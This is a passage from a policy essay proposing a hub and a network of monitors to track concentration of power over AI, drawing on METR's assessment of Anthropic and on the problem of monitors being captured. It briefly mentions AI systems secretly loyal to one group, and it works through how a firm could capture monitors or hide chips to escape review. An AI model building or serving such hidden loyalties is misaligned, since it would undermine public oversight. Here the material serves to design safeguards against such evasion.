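| Model capability | METR, Epoch AI, government AI institutes | Partly: released models only |
| Market shares | OECD, competition authorities | Partly: prices and competitors, but few private contracts |
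| Government contracts | Audit offices, journalists | Partly: published awards, but not classified work |
| Speed of research inside companies | Evaluators with internal access | No |
| Military use | Legislators with security clearance, whistleblowers | No, apart from leaks and official statements |
| Surveillance use | Courts, data-protection authorities, whistleblowers | No, apart from some laws and purchases |

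Market data are best near the start of the supply chain, where there are few sellers. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of AI chip sales at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the most advanced semiconductors at around 90%. Further along, competition authorities would be useful because many can demand documents from companies, which the OECD can't.

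The hub would have to judge what the indicators mean together. A company with a fifth of the world's compute is more worrying if it also runs the only model its country's military can use. Stead and Hobbs also consider AI systems that are loyal to a particular person or group, a loyalty that counting chips or contracts would not reveal.

The hub should list the hidden indicators as "not known" in every report instead of leaving them out. Otherwise a company could appear to lose power when its government work moved from a public contract to a classified one.

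### What METR saw inside Anthropic

The speed of research inside AI companies matters because a company whose AI improves its own successors could pull far ahead of its rivals. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what inside access adds. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

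The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many tests. METR estimated that since October 2025 these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so a monitor that only counted chips would have missed the change.

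Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to two.

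Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. A monitor of power would want that kind of information. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training as examples of commercially sensitive information that the company can't share publicly.

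White refused on Anthropic's behalf to give a House of Commons committee the missing evidence. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish evidence but doesn't prevent a company from showing it to Parliament in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

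He has a good point, but his committee would also need people who could interpret what it received. A second evaluator with the same access would be a better check. Anthropic already works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture and is talking to several others, so it could let one of them review METR's evidence without showing anything to competitors.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, citing METR's small staff, its social ties to AI companies, and an office building it shares with some of their employees. METR disclosed those ties itself. It also disclosed that one member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR's record of public disagreement with Anthropic suggests that these ties don't decide its findings. But SE Gyges is right that Anthropic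 can end METR's access at any time, and METR wrote that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Even with perfect access, data from one company can't show whether power is concentrating. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rivals and they are all progressing at the same pace. If the company then moves 1.9 times as fast for a year while its rivals don't speed up, its lead grows to nearly fourteen months of progress at the original pace. If the rivals speed up equally, the lead doesn't grow. A monitor would therefore need comparable measurements from every leading developer.

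### Six rules for the hub and its nodes

The cases outside AI suggest rules that would make a paired design harder to capture. None of them is enough alone.

Nodes should be free to publish without permission from the hub or from the companies they measure. METR's agreements with Anthropic show how much this freedom can vary within two months. In September, according to METR (2026), Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5 before METR signed off. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed that review, which appeared in October. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact only information that wasn't already public. Even an unused veto can do harm, because a monitor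 that knows about it may soften its first draft. A contract with a company also doesn't protect a node from a hostile law, as in Argentina, or from its own funder, as with FEWS NET.

When a node disagrees with the hub, the hub should print the node's figure and reasons beside its own. Had the IPCC done this in Berlin in 2014, readers of its summary would have learned that figures on income groups existed and that some governments had objected to them. Those governments would probably have vetoed that disclosure too, so members have to accept the rule before they know whom it will embarrass. A company can also quote any dissent as proof that experts are divided. Requiring the dissenter to publish an alternative estimate and its data would discourage empty objections. Brinsa reports that METR attributed its main finding on Anthropic to most of the staff who worked on it, so readers at least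 know that the team was not unanimous.

Nodes should also publish their data and methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and form their own view, trusting only that the evaluator isn't lying. This lets people judge the evaluators too, and makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, concedes that trade secrets and lack of time make full openness impossible. In a report on the Hugging Face break-in, her team explained its methods but did not share its prompts or code. Open station data allowed a sceptic to check the temperature record, and INDEC made its index much harder to check when it stopped releasing individual prices. For AI, publishing data and methods would work well for satellite images and permits but badly for anything a company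 provides in confidence.

Capping each funder's share of a node's income at 25% would let the node keep at least three-quarters of that income if any one funder left, whereas FEWS NET lost all of its funding at once. But a cap can also shrink a node's budget. If a group receives $1 million from one foundation and $1.2 million from several small donors, a 25% cap would let the foundation give only $400,000, and the budget would fall from $2.2 million to $1.6 million. The foundation could instead pay part of the money into a reserve that it can't take back. The cap should also count gifts in kind, such as free use of a company's models, and several funders with the same main donor should count as one.

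Fixed publication dates would prevent delays like the one that has held up the IPCC's next reports. The UN's AI panel already has to report every year, though its first report shows that a deadline can let errors through. Nodes also need to set a deadline for companies to review drafts. METR published its assessment a week after its staff finished at Anthropic, but a company with a right to review a draft and no time limit could delay publication until the findings were out of date. If a report isn't ready by its publication date, the hub should publish what it has and list what is missing.

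Finally, the hub should have to answer a node's alarm within a set time, perhaps thirty days, and say whether it agrees, disagrees or can't tell. Famine monitoring comes closest to this, and its review committee has confirmed some of FEWS NET's findings and rejected others. A quick answer can still be a bad one, as when the IPCC's chair dismissed the Indian paper on glaciers, so someone who didn't write the disputed finding should prepare the reply. The hub also has to decide which organisations count as nodes, or companies could fund new ones to send it more alarms than it can answer. Companies would also have reason to influence that decision, so the hub should make it by published criteria, such as open methods and the funding cap.

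### Four estimates of one firm's compute

The way a hub combines estimates can determine how easy the hub is to mislead. Suppose the hub must review any firm whose share of the world's AI compute exceeds 35%, and four nodes estimate one firm's share at 22%, 38%, 41% and 44%. The mean is 36.25% and the median (the midpoint of the middle two estimates) is 39.5%, so either would trigger a review.

Suppose the firm captures the node that reported 22% and makes it report 5%. The mean falls to 32%, below the threshold, but the median doesn't change.

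| Situation | Estimates (%) | Mean (%) | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nodes honest | 22, 38, 41, 44 | 36.25 | 39.5 |
| Lowest node captured | 5, 38, 41, 44 | 32 | 39.5 |
| Highest node captured | 22, 38, 41, 5 | 26.5 | 30 |
| Firm hides 30% of its chips from all four | 15.4, 26.6, 28.7, 30.8 | 25.4 | 27.7 |

The median holds up well in the second row because the captured node was already the lowest. If the firm captures the node that reported 44%, the median drops to 30% and there is no review. Capturing either of the two middle nodes would also bring it below 35%. A fifth node reporting 40% would keep the median at 38% or above whichever single node the firm captured, but capturing two nodes could still bring it below 35%.

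The hub should also investigate why one honest node reported 22% when the others reported around 40%. The firm might own about 40% of the world's compute and rent out nearly half of that to other companies. A node that counts only the chips the firm uses would then report 22%, while nodes that count all the chips it owns would report about 40%. All four could be right, and averaging them would hide the most useful fact, which is how much of its compute the firm rents out.

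Neither the mean nor the median helps if all four nodes take the firm's chip count from its own disclosures. Suppose the firm leaves out 30% of its chips and the nodes' estimate of the world total stays the same. Each node's estimate of the firm's share then falls by 30%, as in the last row, and none is above the threshold, even though the firm hasn't captured any of the nodes.

A fifth node that worked from satellite images and permits might still put the share at 40%. But the median of all five estimates would be only 28.7%, because the formula treats the one independent estimate as an outlier. A better method would group the estimates by data source and then compare the groups. That would give 27.7% from the company's figures and 40% from the images and permits, and a gap that large should trigger a review whatever the average is.

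### Objections

A hub can steer attention without falsifying anything. If it never studies concentration of power, or covers it only deep in a long report, most ministers will hear little about it. A founding rule could require the hub to report on a fixed list of indicators every year, and its duty to answer alarms would let nodes raise other indicators. The hub would still write the summary, and no rule can make it emphasise the right finding. Nodes with their own readers could partly make up for this.

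Critics can also object that the best-informed nodes depend on the companies they monitor. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet METR could not have made its assessment if Anthropic had refused it access. Nodes that use only public evidence avoid this dependence but see much less, so a hub needs both kinds. The hub should also publish the requests each company refused, to discourage refusals.

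A legal right of access would be stronger, because evaluators would no longer need the company's goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists several gaps in British regulation, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. But a law could make evaluators depend on the government instead, and a government can abuse its legal powers, as Argentina's did when it used a consumer law to silence economists. Access rights in several countries would make it harder for one government to shut every evaluator out.

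Secrecy is a harder problem. A monitor could publish excellent figures on compute and market shares while missing a government's secret use of AI to identify dissidents or automate its security forces, which may be the most dangerous concentration of power. Whistleblowers and legislators with security clearances would sometimes find out, though legislators often can't tell anyone and may belong to the governing party. The monitor could still track things that make secret abuse easier, such as a military's dependence on one supplier or a new surveillance law, but it could not determine whether the abuse was happening.

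Even an accurate warning may come too late. Stead and Hobbs distinguish between gradual gains in access to advanced AI, rapid gains from a sudden research breakthrough, and instantaneous gains, for example when someone steals or seizes a system. Yearly reports suit only gradual gains, and may be too slow even for some of those. If a firm's share of compute grows by a third each year, it rises from 35% to 50% in about fifteen months. A yearly report might appear almost a year after the firm crossed the 35% threshold, leaving about three months to act before it reached 50%. Nodes should therefore update their figures at least every quarter, and governments should decide in advance what they will do when a firm crosses the threshold. A monitor can't stop a sudden seizure of power, but earlier reports could show which systems would be most dangerous if someone stole or seized them.

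### One treaty body, or no hub at all

Supporters of a single treaty body can argue that the most important facts are in company records and classified contracts, so monitors with no right to see them will always be guessing. A treaty could provide that right, along with compulsory dues and one official verdict. The IAEA has found things in Iran and North Korea that no satellite could have shown. If governments were willing to grant the same access to AI companies' customer records, a treaty body would probably be better than any number of private groups at measuring who uses the world's compute.

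However, the countries with the most AI power would have to agree to it. The test-ban treaty is still not in force thirty years after governments adopted it, and the draft agreement on superintelligence offers the United States and China a veto to get them to join. A treaty body for AI power would also have to report on its own members. Governments might let inspectors count a company's chips, but they are much less likely to let them study how their own police and armies use AI.

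A network without a hub needs no treaty, and it already exists in a loose form. Epoch AI, the OECD, METR and Stanford's AI Index can each publish without the others' approval, so a government that wanted to suppress the evidence would have to stop each of them separately. Much of the confusion in their figures comes from different definitions, and they could reduce it by agreeing to report the compute a company owns separately from the compute it uses. A common scale, like the one used in famine monitoring, might provide some of the benefits of a hub.

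This plan's weakness is that nobody has to use the common scale or explain why two figures still differ, so companies and governments could keep quoting whichever number suited them. A hub also makes it harder for officials to say they never saw a warning. In Argentina, the average announced by the legislators was the figure people wrote into labour contracts and used in court.

The network of monitors is the best place to start, because it can agree on definitions now, and a synthesizer without several good monitors would only repeat what its main source reported. The UN panel could then compare the monitors' figures in its annual report and respond to their warnings. It would need no new powers to do this, because its job is already to assess existing evidence. A treaty would be worth negotiating mainly to obtain records that companies and governments won't share voluntarily, especially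 the names of customers who rent the largest computing clusters.
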